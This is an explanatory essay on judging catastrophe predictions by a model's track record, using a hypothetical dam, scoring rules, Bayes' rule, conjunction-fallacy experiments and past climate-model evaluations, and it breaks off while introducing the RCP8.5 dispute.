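# How far belief in a predicted catastrophe should depend on the reliability of the model behind it

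## The question and the concepts it needs

Warnings of catastrophe nearly always rest on a model. A model here means anything that generates predictions, including a computer simulation, a theory, a chain of argument, an extrapolated trend or the judgement of an experienced forecaster. Climate scientists have simulations of a warmer planet, epidemiologists have equations for the spread of a disease, and physicists have calculated the chance that a particle accelerator could cause a disaster. People who expect disaster from artificial intelligence rely mostly on arguments and expert opinion. Nobody can have checked a model against a catastrophe that has never happened, so belief in its prediction has to depend on how well the model has predicted other things. Philosophers, statisticians and risk analysts disagree about how strongly that record can support the prediction.

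Suppose a city lies below a large earth dam that has never failed. The city's engineers have a computer model of the dam and the river behind it. The model has predicted ten smaller problems, such as leaks and landslides along the bank, and six of those predictions came true. Now it predicts that the dam will burst within ten years and flood the lower half of the city. How strongly should the city council believe this?

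### Three answers

One answer is six-tenths. The model has been right six times in ten, so the council should believe it to that degree, and half as strongly if the record were three in ten. On this proportional answer, belief rises and falls in step with the model's reliability. It has a respectable relative in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls evidence proportionism, the principle that a rational person's confidence in a claim varies directly with the strength of her total evidence for it. (A track record is only part of the total evidence, so the proportional answer is a good deal narrower than the principle.)

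A harsher version appears in Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against putting numbers on human extinction from AI. It argues that a probability is useful only if it can be checked against events and corrected. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could check his figure. Good forecasters earn trust in a similar way, by answering hundreds of short-range questions about kinds of events that have happened before. Human extinction has no such history, and Cosmos Institute concludes that a forecaster's skill with elections is no evidence about it. By that test, a record of six correct predictions out of ten on leaks and landslips would add little support to the prediction of a burst dam.

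A council member might think the model's reliability is beside the point, since the dam could burst, everybody understands how, and half a city is at stake. On this precautionary view, a plausible scenario deserves concern whatever the model's record. Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, defends a careful form of this view with climate change in mind. He argues that people should act, and ignore questions of probability beyond a minimal level of likelihood, when the possible losses are massive, when scientists understand the mechanism well and can see the conditions for it accumulating, and when prevention does not cost too much. He insists that a probability isn't small just because it is unknown.

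Shue's conditions rule out many scenarios, including those that are merely coherent, because someone must observe the danger building up (for example, water already seeping through the core of the dam). His conclusion also concerns what to do rather than what to believe. A council could accept it and strengthen the dam while still thinking a burst unlikely.

The adjustment answer starts with what the council would believe without the model. Perhaps one dam in five hundred of this type bursts in any ten years. The model gives the council a reason to move away from that figure, and the model's reliability determines only how far. If the model is worthless, the council's estimate stays at one in five hundred, whereas the proportional answer would put it at zero.

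*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this reasoning to the opposite case, in which a scientific calculation gives a low probability of disaster. The paper argues that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The theory or the model may be wrong, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. When the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, the paper treats that probability as suspect. The resulting credence is a weighted average of what the model supports and what one would believe if it were unsound. So an unreliable model should affect the council's belief less than a reliable one would, whether or not it predicts a burst.

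### Credence, plausibility and base rates

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences have to obey the rules of probability, so a person's credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows how someone who breaks that rule can lose money. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both bets, she pays $105 and gets back exactly $100 whether or not the claim is true.

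The figures that AI researchers quote as p(doom), their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, are credences. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and the estimates differ accordingly. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics gave 0.001 and a group of worried experts gave 0.25, which is 250 times higher. Neither figure breaks the rules of probability, which exclude credences that are inconsistent with one another but allow credences that are badly informed.

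Plausibility, in the everyday sense, is the judgement that a scenario is coherent and could happen, without any estimate of its probability. For example, the prediction that an American chosen at random on 1 January 2000 would die within the year is plausible, since people die of familiar causes every day, but it is improbable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this example, about 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died that year, which makes the probability 0.0087, or roughly one in 115.

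Lohn uses a die to pull apart questions that people tend to run together. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. How likely is a star? A third of the faces you have seen carry one, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate. How sure can you be, on the evidence, that a star will come up? Only one face out of six certainly has one, which gives 1/6. Could a star come up? Four faces might have one, so 4/6. An expert who tells a minister that a catastrophe is "quite possible" may have any of these in mind. (Lohn also gives the words Belief and Plausibility, with capitals, a technical meaning as measures of evidence, which is not the everyday one.)

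The one in 115 above is a base rate, the frequency with which something happens in a group of cases. Statisticians and philosophers call the group a reference class, and the base rate can depend heavily on which class is chosen. Suppose the randomly chosen American turns out to be 75 or older. About 16.6 million people are in that class, and 1.36 million of them died in 2000, so its base rate is 0.082, more than nine times the earlier figure. Both base rates are correct, and the same person belongs to both classes.

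Most people would take the narrower class here, but a disaster that has no precedent may have no obvious class. The council could compare its dam with earth dams of the same height, earth dams of the same age, or dams that a model had flagged as dangerous, and get a different figure each time. Cosmos Institute raises the same problem for extinction from AI, which could be classed with failures of new technology or with catastrophes that befall a whole species. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem is not limited to people who define probability as frequency, because people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief face their own variant of it.

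### Scoring a forecaster

A model's track record is the list of its past predictions, each with its outcome and a score. Counting correct predictions, as with the dam model's six in ten, works for yes-or-no predictions. Many forecasters state probabilities instead, and a forecast of 0.8 is neither right nor wrong when the event happens.

Suppose a forecaster named Ana makes ten predictions. She gives five events a probability of 0.8 and five others a probability of 0.2. Of the events she put at 0.8, four happen; of those she put at 0.2, one does. Her stated probabilities match the frequencies exactly, and that match is calibration. (With so few predictions, luck could easily produce it.)

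A scoring rule grades each stated probability against what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the two best-known rules in a form where a lower score is better. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. On eight of her ten predictions, Ana favored the actual outcome and was off by 0.2, so she scores 0.04 on each. On the other two she was off by 0.8 and scores 0.64 on each, which makes her average 0.16. The logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, Ana scores 0.22 on each of the eight and 1.61 on each of the two, for an average of 0.50.

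Two other forecasters, Ben and Carla, predict the same ten events. Ben gives every event a probability of 0.5. Carla favors the same outcome as Ana each time but with far more confidence, giving probabilities of 0.99 or 0.01.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.5 throughout | 0.25 | 0.69 |
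| Carla | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Ben is also perfectly calibrated, since five of the ten events happened, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which five, so both scores rank him behind Ana. Carla beats Ben on the Brier score but does much worse than him on the logarithmic score, where her two confident mistakes each carry a penalty of 4.61. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such reversals among imperfect forecasters can persist even with unlimited data, so whoever picks the rule has to decide which mistakes matter most. If a forecaster gives a disaster a probability of zero and it happens, the penalty is 1 on the Brier score, which is the maximum, and infinite on the logarithmic score. Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

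Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating her real credence. If Ana believes 0.8 and says 0.8, her expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If she says 1, it rises to 0.20. A simpler rule that used the absolute difference between p and y as the penalty would favor exaggeration, because her expected penalty would be 0.32 for saying 0.8 and only 0.20 for saying 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend proper rules because such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

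### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule fixes how much a new piece of evidence should change a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial, so that a probability of 0.2 becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example with one sick patient for every four healthy ones. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3. A positive result therefore turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. In a population with one sick person for every 999 healthy ones, the same test has the same likelihood ratio,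 but a positive result raises the probability to only about 0.003.

For the dam, the model's prediction takes the place of the positive test. The council would want to know how often the model predicts a burst for dams that go on to burst, and how often for dams that hold. Six in ten is instead the share of predictions that came true, which reverses the condition and the outcome. Reversing them can change a probability greatly. In the mortality figures, a person aged 75 or older had a probability of 0.082 of dying that year, while a person who died had a probability of 0.57 of being 75 or older.

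Bayes' rule also doesn't supply the starting odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians allow any starting credences that cohere with one another. Objective Bayesians also want freedom from bias, which they take to mean, roughly, spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Counting the sick gives the starting odds for the patients, but the odds of an unprecedented disaster come from a disputed reference class or from someone's judgement, so two careful people can start with very different odds.

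### Reliability and the range of a model

Reliability is the probability that a model is adequate for the question at hand. Meteorologists and statisticians also use the word in a different sense, for one component of a forecaster's score, as in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). A track record is evidence about reliability, sometimes strong evidence, but it covers earlier questions rather than the one at hand.

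The idea of adequacy comes from the philosopher Wendy Parker, whose view is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Philosophy of Climate Science*. She argues that nobody can confirm a climate model as a whole, because every such model is known to be wrong somewhere. Scientists can at most find it adequate for a particular purpose. For example, they might be right to trust a model on the rise in global temperature by 2100 but not at all on rainfall. The philosopher Joel Katzav doubts that scientists can usually establish even this, and thinks the models can at best show a range of possible futures. *The Philosophy of Climate Science* calls his view too pessimistic, because scientists in other fields make such assessments successfully.

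Climate scientists have roughly quantified the reliability of their own models. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that global temperature had at least a 66% probability of falling within the range that held 90% of the models' results. The panel used the lower figure to allow for the chance that the models are substantially wrong.

A model with a good record can still give a bad answer to a question outside the range in which it was tested. A rule that children grow six centimetres a year works well between the ages of four and ten, but it predicts that a ten-year-old who is 1.38 metres tall will be 3.18 metres tall at forty. Climate models can have the same problem. Scientists may have tuned a model on data from a world with ice across the Arctic Sea, and quite different processes may govern the region once the ice has melted. All ten of the dam model's scored predictions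 concerned a dam that was still standing, so the model could be excellent at predicting leaks and landslips even if the part that describes how wet earth gives way is wrong.

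## Stating the scenario, and why a convincing story need not be a probable one

The dam model's prediction specifies an event, a place and a deadline, but most warnings start out as stories. An engineer might tell the council that the dam is old, that storms are getting worse, and that one wet spring the core could give way and the river could flood the lower city. Everyone in the room can picture this, but nobody could say afterwards whether the engineer had been right. For example, it is unclear whether a bad leak in twelve years' time that flooded only the cellars would confirm the warning.

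### From a story to a claim

To judge the warning, the council needs an outcome and a date. "Before the end of 2036 the dam bursts, and water at least a metre deep covers half of the lower city" is specific enough, because anyone could check on 1 January 2037 whether it had happened. Without a date, a warning can be nearly certain to come true and still give the council no reason to act this year, because almost any earth dam will eventually fail if nobody maintains it.

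The council also needs the steps between today and the flood, because different models usually stand behind different steps.

| Step | What the estimate rests on | What has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| A storm fills the reservoir | Rainfall records, extrapolated to rarer storms | Many ordinary storms, very few extreme ones |
| Water seeps through the core and weakens it | The computer model | Its scored predictions about leaks |
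| The core gives way before engineers can lower the water | The computer model and the chief engineer's judgement | Nothing, since this dam has never failed |
| Deep water reaches the lower city | A flood map | Smaller floods on the same river |

The model's record is relevant mostly to the second row. The third row contains an assumption left unstated in the story, that the engineers will fail to drain the reservoir in time.

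### Why detail persuades

Writing down the steps has a cost, because a story with its steps filled in sounds more likely than the bare outcome. Logically it can't be. Every case in which a storm comes and the dam bursts is also a case in which the dam bursts, so the probability of both together can never exceed the probability of the burst:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

This is the conjunction rule, and the mistake of ranking the combination above one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how readily people commit it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that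 she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group of 75 still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When offered a hypothetical $10 bet on either description, 56% of 60 students chose the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error.

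The experiments closest to predictions of catastrophe used future events. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the probability of several events in the following year. For one of these, half the students saw "a massive flood somewhere in North America" that drowns more than 1,000 people. The other half saw an earthquake in California that causes a flood in which more than 1,000 people drown. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood anywhere on the continent and 3.1% for the flood with an earthquake behind it. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating the average.)

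Professionals did no better when the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of them were analysts who forecast or planned for a living. One group put the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%, more than three times as high. Respondents put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22% by itself and at 0.36% when it was combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

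Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. That makes the result more worrying for anyone who reads forecasts, because a council normally sees only one version too. It also weakens the objection about wording, because forecasters who read only about the suspension had no reason to assume it meant a suspension without an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result by the link between cause and effect. People can easily judge how likely a rupture would be if Russia invaded Poland, and that high probability raises their estimate of the two events happening together. A question about heart attacks supports this explanation. When the researchers asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% of students picked the combination. The share fell to 29% when the question combined one man's heart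 attack with the age of another, unrelated man.

How often people make this error depends a good deal on how the question is worded. When asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many were over 55. The problems were designed to provoke the fallacy, so none of these rates shows how common it is in ordinary forecasting. But the differences between them suggest a simple precaution. The council could ask how many of 1,000 similar dams will burst in ten years, and only then how many will burst in the way the engineer describes.

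A detail can justify a higher credence when someone has checked it. If the engineer says that water is already coming through the core at a certain point, and instruments there confirm it, the council has new evidence and should think a burst more likely. If he only adds that the storm will come in April, the story becomes more convincing but less probable.

### Naming the ways it could happen

People also tend to judge an event more probable when its sub-cases are listed, even when the list adds no information. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. The Linda experiments include a small example. On a scale from 1 to 9, one group rated "bank teller" at 3.3 on average, and another rated "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" at 3.9. The two phrases cover the same women, but mentioning the feminist movement made the description fit Linda better.

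The gap is larger when people rely on memory. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, although that class contains all the "-ing" words and others such as "present" and "content". Words are easier to recall by the ending "-ing" than by their sixth letter.

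Unpacking an event into its possible causes can correct an estimate of its probability as well as inflate it. Tversky and Kahneman note that people who reason from scenarios judge an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps to be more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. A burst dam is the second kind of outcome, since it could be caused by a storm, an earthquake, a jammed gate or a badly repaired pipe. A council that has thought only about storms should probably raise its estimate when it hears the other causes.

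A forecaster who breaks a scenario into parts should still check that the probabilities of the parts are consistent with that of the whole. The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, gives the example of someone who assigns a 50% chance each to war, war with Russia and war with China. These figures are inconsistent unless the two wars would always happen together. His own first attempt to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work had a similar fault. It had so many "other" categories that his probability of failure for "other reasons" reached 75%.

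### Multiplying too many doubts

Someone who has learned to distrust detailed stories may break every prediction into steps, give each a cautious probability and multiply them. This can make the estimate far too low. The entry *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to become the Republican candidate for president: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put the chance of nomination at 2%.

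By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the remaining two. *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. It places the error in Silver's estimates for the later stages, which should have assumed that Trump had already passed the earlier ones.

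An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass any stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass with probability 0.4. His chance of passing any single stage, considered in isolation, was then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, which is exactly 0.5. But every victory is evidence that he is strong, so the chance of passing rises as he goes along:

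| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing, given that he passed all earlier stages | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The product of these six numbers is about 11%, seven times the 1.6% that comes from using 50% throughout. After four wins, the chance of winning the last two is 72%. Different starting figures would change these results, but multiplying the separate chances gives too low a result whenever one hidden quality helps a candidate at every stage.

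Silver came to think his number was too low as well. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he admitted that his early forecasts were educated guesses made without a statistical model, and that there were too few past nominations to justify such a low figure. He also pointed out that a single event is a poor test of a probability. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees that the forecasts lacked a model but is harsher about the evidence, which he says had long pointed to Trump.

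Yudkowsky, whose criticism jefftk quotes, gives two more reasons such a product can be too low. The analyst may treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can shrink almost any estimate by listing more stages. Ten steps at 0.8 each give 0.11, while ten at 0.95 give 0.60, and few people can tell by introspection whether 0.8 or 0.95 is the right figure. *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that readers who know about overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy are especially easy to persuade this way. Yudkowsky advises giving up the method altogether.

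That goes too far, because the arithmetic itself is correct. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has this form. In defence of the method, jefftk points to businesses that estimate what share of people will get through each step on the way to a purchase and multiply the shares. He says that this works much better than guessing the final share directly, though he gives no figures. Such a business can count how many people reached each step and how many went on, so its probabilities are conditional without anyone having to imagine anything. Nobody has counts like that for the last steps of an unprecedented disaster. The estimator has to imagine that several surprising things have already happened and then revise everything else he believes accordingly, which jefftk concedes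 is really hard.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is sound when each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, and when the estimator adds in the other routes to the same outcome and is willing to give a step a probability of 0.99 if the evidence supports it. It also helps to estimate the outcome directly, such as from a base rate. If the council's four steps give one in fifty thousand but dams of this type burst once in five hundred, someone should find out which step accounts for the difference before anyone relies on either number.

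### What people mean by "plausible"

Risk analysts often avoid such numbers and call a scenario plausible instead, though not all of them use the word in its everyday sense. Glette-Iversen and colleagues reviewed the research on the term in 2022 and concluded that plausibility is a measure of uncertainty that combines likelihood with a judgement about the knowledge behind it. On that account, an expert who calls a burst plausible is describing both how likely it is and how well anyone understands it, and the listener can't separate the two.

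The distinction matters in scenario planning, where a group works out several possible futures to prepare for them. Its practitioners ask for extreme but "plausible" outcomes because they expect the word to stretch people's thinking further than "probable" would. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested this expectation in an experiment published in 2025 in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. They recruited 264 adults with university degrees through the website Prolific and showed them diagrams, some simple and some complex, of the forces that drive COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. Participants also saw a recent figure for each, 2,989 deaths in a month and a median price of £264,244. They then had to give a high and a low value for some months ahead. One group was asked for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values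 and a third for "surprising" values.

"Surprising" produced the widest ranges on both topics. For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was £174,000 with the simple diagram and £213,000 with the complex one. The gaps were £100,000 and £83,000 for "plausible", and £66,000 and £85,000 for "probable". The diagram's complexity had no detectable effect.

The paper's abstract reports no significant difference between "plausible" and "probable", but on house prices the "plausible" range was significantly wider, though the effect was small and the p-value of 0.039 came from a one-sided test. On COVID-19 deaths there was no significant difference. In a later questionnaire, people who had worked with "surprising" grouped the statements about probability and plausibility together, while those who had worked with "plausible" partly separated them. The participants were members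 of the public working alone for about twenty minutes, whereas real scenario planning brings experts together for days. The experiment gives little reason to expect an audience to hear the difference between the two words, though it doesn't show that they mean the same thing. An expert who means "this could happen, and I have no idea how likely it is" should say so in full.

### Stories without probabilities

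In *Storylines* (2018), the climate scientists Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues define a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of past events or of plausible future events. They assign it no probability in advance, so they do not consider it a prediction. They argue that probabilities taken from a collection of climate models can mislead, because the models share some errors and the observed record is too short to test long-range projections directly. Models may also shift storm tracks in different ways, and averaging them can produce a blurred result that none of them predicts.

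One of their examples is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front arrived on 8 October and brought heavy snow. A warm front followed two days later, with a narrow band of very moist air that ran straight into the mountains. Rain and melting snow caused floods and mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel. A very local air circulation brought more than three times as much rain and snow to slopes facing southeast as to those facing northwest. The weather models did not capture this circulation, so nobody had forecast the event.

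From there, scientists can ask what the same weather would do in a warmer climate. Warmer air would carry more moisture to the Alps. Such events should become rarer in autumn and more common in winter, when frozen ground would send more water straight into the rivers, although colder snow would melt more slowly. These conditional claims can be well founded even if nobody knows how often that pattern of winds will return. A planner can also work backwards from a weak point, such as the tunnel, and ask what weather would overwhelm it.

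New York's subway shows what this sort of preparation can achieve. Official reports had warned since 1995 that a hurricane could flood the system, and later studies simulated particular storms. The city still opened a station at South Ferry in 2009, costing about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it, and it did not reopen until 2017. But the same studies had led the transit authority to remove signal equipment from vulnerable tunnels just before the storm. Shepherd and colleagues think this let most of the subway restart within a week rather than perhaps a month.

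They recommend storylines partly because people respond to events they can picture and tend to underrate dangers they have never experienced. This helps if the audience's estimate is too low. But it relies on the same habit of mind that led the forecasters in Istanbul to rate an invasion and a diplomatic rupture together as more probable than the rupture alone. A vivid storyline will raise people's estimates whether or not they were too low, and because it carries no probability, it doesn't show how far they should rise. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but call scenarios highly misleading as the main tool for assessing probability.

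The dam council could use a storyline in which heavy rain falls on late snow while the spillway gate is jammed. By working through it, the council might find that nobody can reach the gate once the access road floods. If the repair is cheap, that problem is worth fixing even if the scenario is very unlikely. To choose between rebuilding the dam and building a hospital, the council also needs to check the rainfall records and the maintenance log to learn how often such rain comes and how often the gate jams.

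## Scoring the model's past predictions

The engineers told the council that their model had been right six times out of ten. Anyone using that figure should first ask how they counted. They may have adjusted the model after two of the leaks and then listed both as successes. The bank may leak in most wet springs, so a caretaker with no model could have done as well. One or two of the failures may also have occurred because the engineers entered a forecast of heavy rain that never came.

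### From a list of predictions to a score

A fair record starts with predictions written down before the outcome, including the ones that failed. It helps if an outsider keeps the list. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the Forecast Hub, a public archive of COVID-19 forecasts. By May 2022, it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Because teams filed their forecasts in real time, nobody could choose afterwards which ones to count.

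The scorer should then remove any outcome that the modellers used to build the model. Most complex models contain quantities that nobody can measure directly, so modellers tune them, adjusting them until the output matches past data. A good hindcast (a run of the model over past years) may show only that the tuning worked. If the dam engineers used the leaks of 2012 and 2015 to estimate how easily water passes through the core, the model's success with those leaks is no evidence that it can predict the next one.

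What remains needs a baseline, some simple forecast that requires no model. If the bank leaks in six springs out of ten, a person who predicts a leak every spring will also be right six times in ten. For quantities, a common baseline is "no change", and a skill score compares the two errors:

skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error)

Suppose the model predicts that seepage through the dam will rise by 30 litres a minute, and it rises by 20. The model is off by 10 and the baseline forecast of no change is off by 20, so the model's skill score is 0.5. A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than the baseline scores 0, and one worse than the baseline scores below 0.

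The model's score also depends on the rainfall figures the engineers fed into it. The dam model predicts how much water will seep through if a given amount of rain falls, so the engineers can test it by running it again with the rain that actually fell. But the council wants to know whether the dam will burst, and for that it needs the rainfall forecast to be right as well, so the model and the forecast should be scored separately.

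### Fifty years of climate projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored old climate models against measured temperatures. They found eleven papers from before the early 1990s that gave both a projection of global temperature and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. These papers contained fourteen projections, the oldest from 1970, to which they added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They compared the warming in each of the seventeen projections with five temperature records, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection, if earlier. They left the IPCC's 2007 report out of the main count because ten years is too short to separate a trend from natural variation.

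Ten of the seventeen projections were consistent with the measurements, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and measured warming included zero. Four overestimated the warming and three underestimated it.

Some of the seven failures had little to do with the models' physics. People who run a climate model have to supply future amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. The combined effect of these is called radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, measured in watts per square metre. In eight of the seventeen cases, the assumed forcing was clearly stronger or weaker than the actual forcing. Emissions depend largely on economic growth and government policy, which atmospheric physicists aren't expected to forecast.

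Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing. They multiplied it by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to get a figure in degrees:

implied transient climate response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 0.9 °C of warming from an extra 1.5 watts per square metre, and the world then warmed by 0.6 °C from an extra 1.0 watt per square metre. The temperature forecast was 50% too high, but the whole error came from the input. The model and the real world both warmed by 0.6 °C per extra watt, which implies a response of about 2.2 °C for a doubling of CO2. When scored on this implied response, fourteen of the seventeen projections were consistent with the observations.

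The best-known of these predictions is from 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen presented his model's results to Congress. He ran the model with three emissions scenarios. Scenario B, which he thought "perhaps the most plausible of the three", gave about 54% more warming than occurred. But its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because Hansen overestimated future levels of methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model warmed by roughly a fifth too much for a given forcing. That excess is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

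Critics had judged Hansen's model by the temperatures it predicted. In 2018 Michaels and Maue argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that it had greatly over-forecast warming. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, repeated the charge in its reply, *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be*, and pointed out that Hansen had called his highest scenario "business as usual". This criticism of the forecast that Congress heard is fair, since the forecast was too high, but the error is a poor measure of the model's physics, which was much closer to correct.

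The correction can count against a model too, as the skill scores show.

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC first report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
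| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mitchell's temperature forecast was excellent partly because two mistakes cancelled. Like several models of the 1970s, his assumed that the atmosphere adjusts at once to a new forcing, which ignores the heat the ocean absorbs and makes the response too strong. He also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for forcing, five projections that had failed became consistent with observations and Mitchell's became inconsistent, so the number of consistent projections rose from ten to fourteen. The average skill did not rise, which is a good reason to be wary of quoting that number by itself.

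The count has other weaknesses. Three of the seventeen projections come from Hansen's 1988 model and two from an earlier model of his, so the projections are not all independent tests. A projection with a short record can also easily count as consistent because its uncertainty is wide. The panel's 2001 projection counts as consistent even though the uncertainty range for its skill on warming per unit of forcing runs from −0.13 to 0.98. The method also assumes that temperature changes linearly with forcing. This assumption fails for scenario C of the 1988 model, where forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, so the model scores 0.28 there and about 0.8 in the other two scenarios.

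Even so, the early results are impressive. In the 1970s many people thought the world had been cooling for decades, so "no change" was a sensible guess, and most of the models beat it comfortably. By 2001 that guess was much easier to beat, because anyone could extend the recent warming. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the record should increase confidence that today's models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That is reasonable for global average temperature over a few decades, which is what the study scored, but the record may not extend to extremes.

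The modellers' inputs were less accurate than their physics. Most of the projections overestimated future carbon dioxide concentrations, some by as much as 40 parts per million, and in the worst cases the projected concentration grew twice as fast as the actual one.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

An input of this kind caused the longest-running argument about recent climate projections. Nobody knows how much the world will emit, so climate modellers use a handful of scenarios that span a wide range, as Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains. RCP8.5, which dates from 2011, had the highest emissions of its generation of scenarios, and its successor, SSP5-8.5, was similar. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold.

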